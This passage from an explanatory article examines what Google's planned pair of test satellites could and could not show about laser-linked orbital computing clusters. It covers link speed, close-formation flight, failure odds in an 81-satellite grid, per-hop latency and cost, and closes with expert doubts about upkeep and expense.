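The pair will be Google's first test of a laser link between moving satellites. Success would answer much of the doubt about aiming.

The two test satellites would not necessarily prove that the laser links can reach the speed Google wants. One pair of transceivers like those in the bench test would carry 800 gigabits per second, a twelfth of the capacity planned for a single beam. Google could add the beam's other colors of light later with fairly little risk. Running several beams side by side is a bigger step, and the satellites would test it only if Google equips them for it and flies them close enough together.

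The test of close flight depends just as much on the distance between the two satellites, which Google has not announced. Satellites can exchange data from hundreds of kilometers apart, as Starlink's do, without the precision a cluster needs. If the pair flies 100 to 200 meters apart, on the same kind of loop as neighbors in Google's cluster, its lasers will have to follow the same changes in direction.

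Google could learn a good deal about how a cluster moves by flying two satellites close together. Satellites in a cluster hardly affect one another's orbits, so adding 79 more would hardly change the forces on the first two. Google could measure how differently air and sunlight push two satellites of the same design, which its own simulation left out. It could also test a controller for months instead of the weeks that McKeen and Manchester simulated.

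But some problems appear only in larger groups. In Google's 81-satellite grid, most satellites have four neighbors, and there are 140 links between nearest neighbors. If each link dropped out for one minute a day, the operators of just two linked satellites might hardly notice. In the grid, at least one link would be missing for more than two hours a day, and the software would have to route data around the gap or make the chips wait.

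Failures also become far more common in a larger cluster. If each satellite has a 1 percent chance of losing control in a year, the chance that at least one does is 2 percent for a pair and 56 percent for 81 satellites. Google therefore can't expect to learn from the pair how a cluster copes with a drifting satellite unless it stages a failure, for example by leaving one satellite uncontrolled for a few hours at a safe distance. Even then, the drifting satellite would have only one neighbor instead of 80.

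Two satellites also don't form a real network, because their data never has to pass through a third. But they could be used to measure the delay at each hop between satellites, a figure missing from the debate about training. If Google measured 5 microseconds instead of the 20 that van Berkel assumed, a message would cross a flat formation of 8,000 satellites in 0.45 milliseconds rather than 1.8. Google could also split a model between the two satellites to measure how often the chips have to wait for data, although this would involve far fewer chips than a real training run.

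Starcloud's and SpaceX's satellites should help answer some of these questions by providing evidence about chips, cooling and cost. But Сизов reports that Google is largely alone in planning links fast enough for satellites to work together on one large job, and that SpaceX's satellites will be too far apart for this. Google will therefore probably have to produce most of the evidence about tight clusters itself.

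### The ground link and the cost

The first satellite needs only a very slow connection to the ground, because the model was already on board and the haiku is about 70 characters long. Google's announced plans for the pair of satellites concern the link between them, so the fast ground link that a working data center needs may still be untested when both missions end.

The flights will show even less about cost. Google can weigh the finished satellites and compare their mass with the power that reaches the chips, which would improve on estimates based on Starlink. But a prototype costs more to build than a mass-produced satellite, and the price of a launch depends mostly on SpaceX.

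Brandon Lucia, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who raised the problem of heat, told NPR that the idea sounds "very sci-fi" but that researchers have already proved much of the technology. Lucia is more concerned about upkeep. Its cost and complexity grow "by a factor of 10, maybe a factor of 100" in orbit, Lucia said, so the payoff has to be big.

Beals similarly told NPR that it doesn't help much that computing in orbit is technically possible "if it's always going to be too expensive to be practical."
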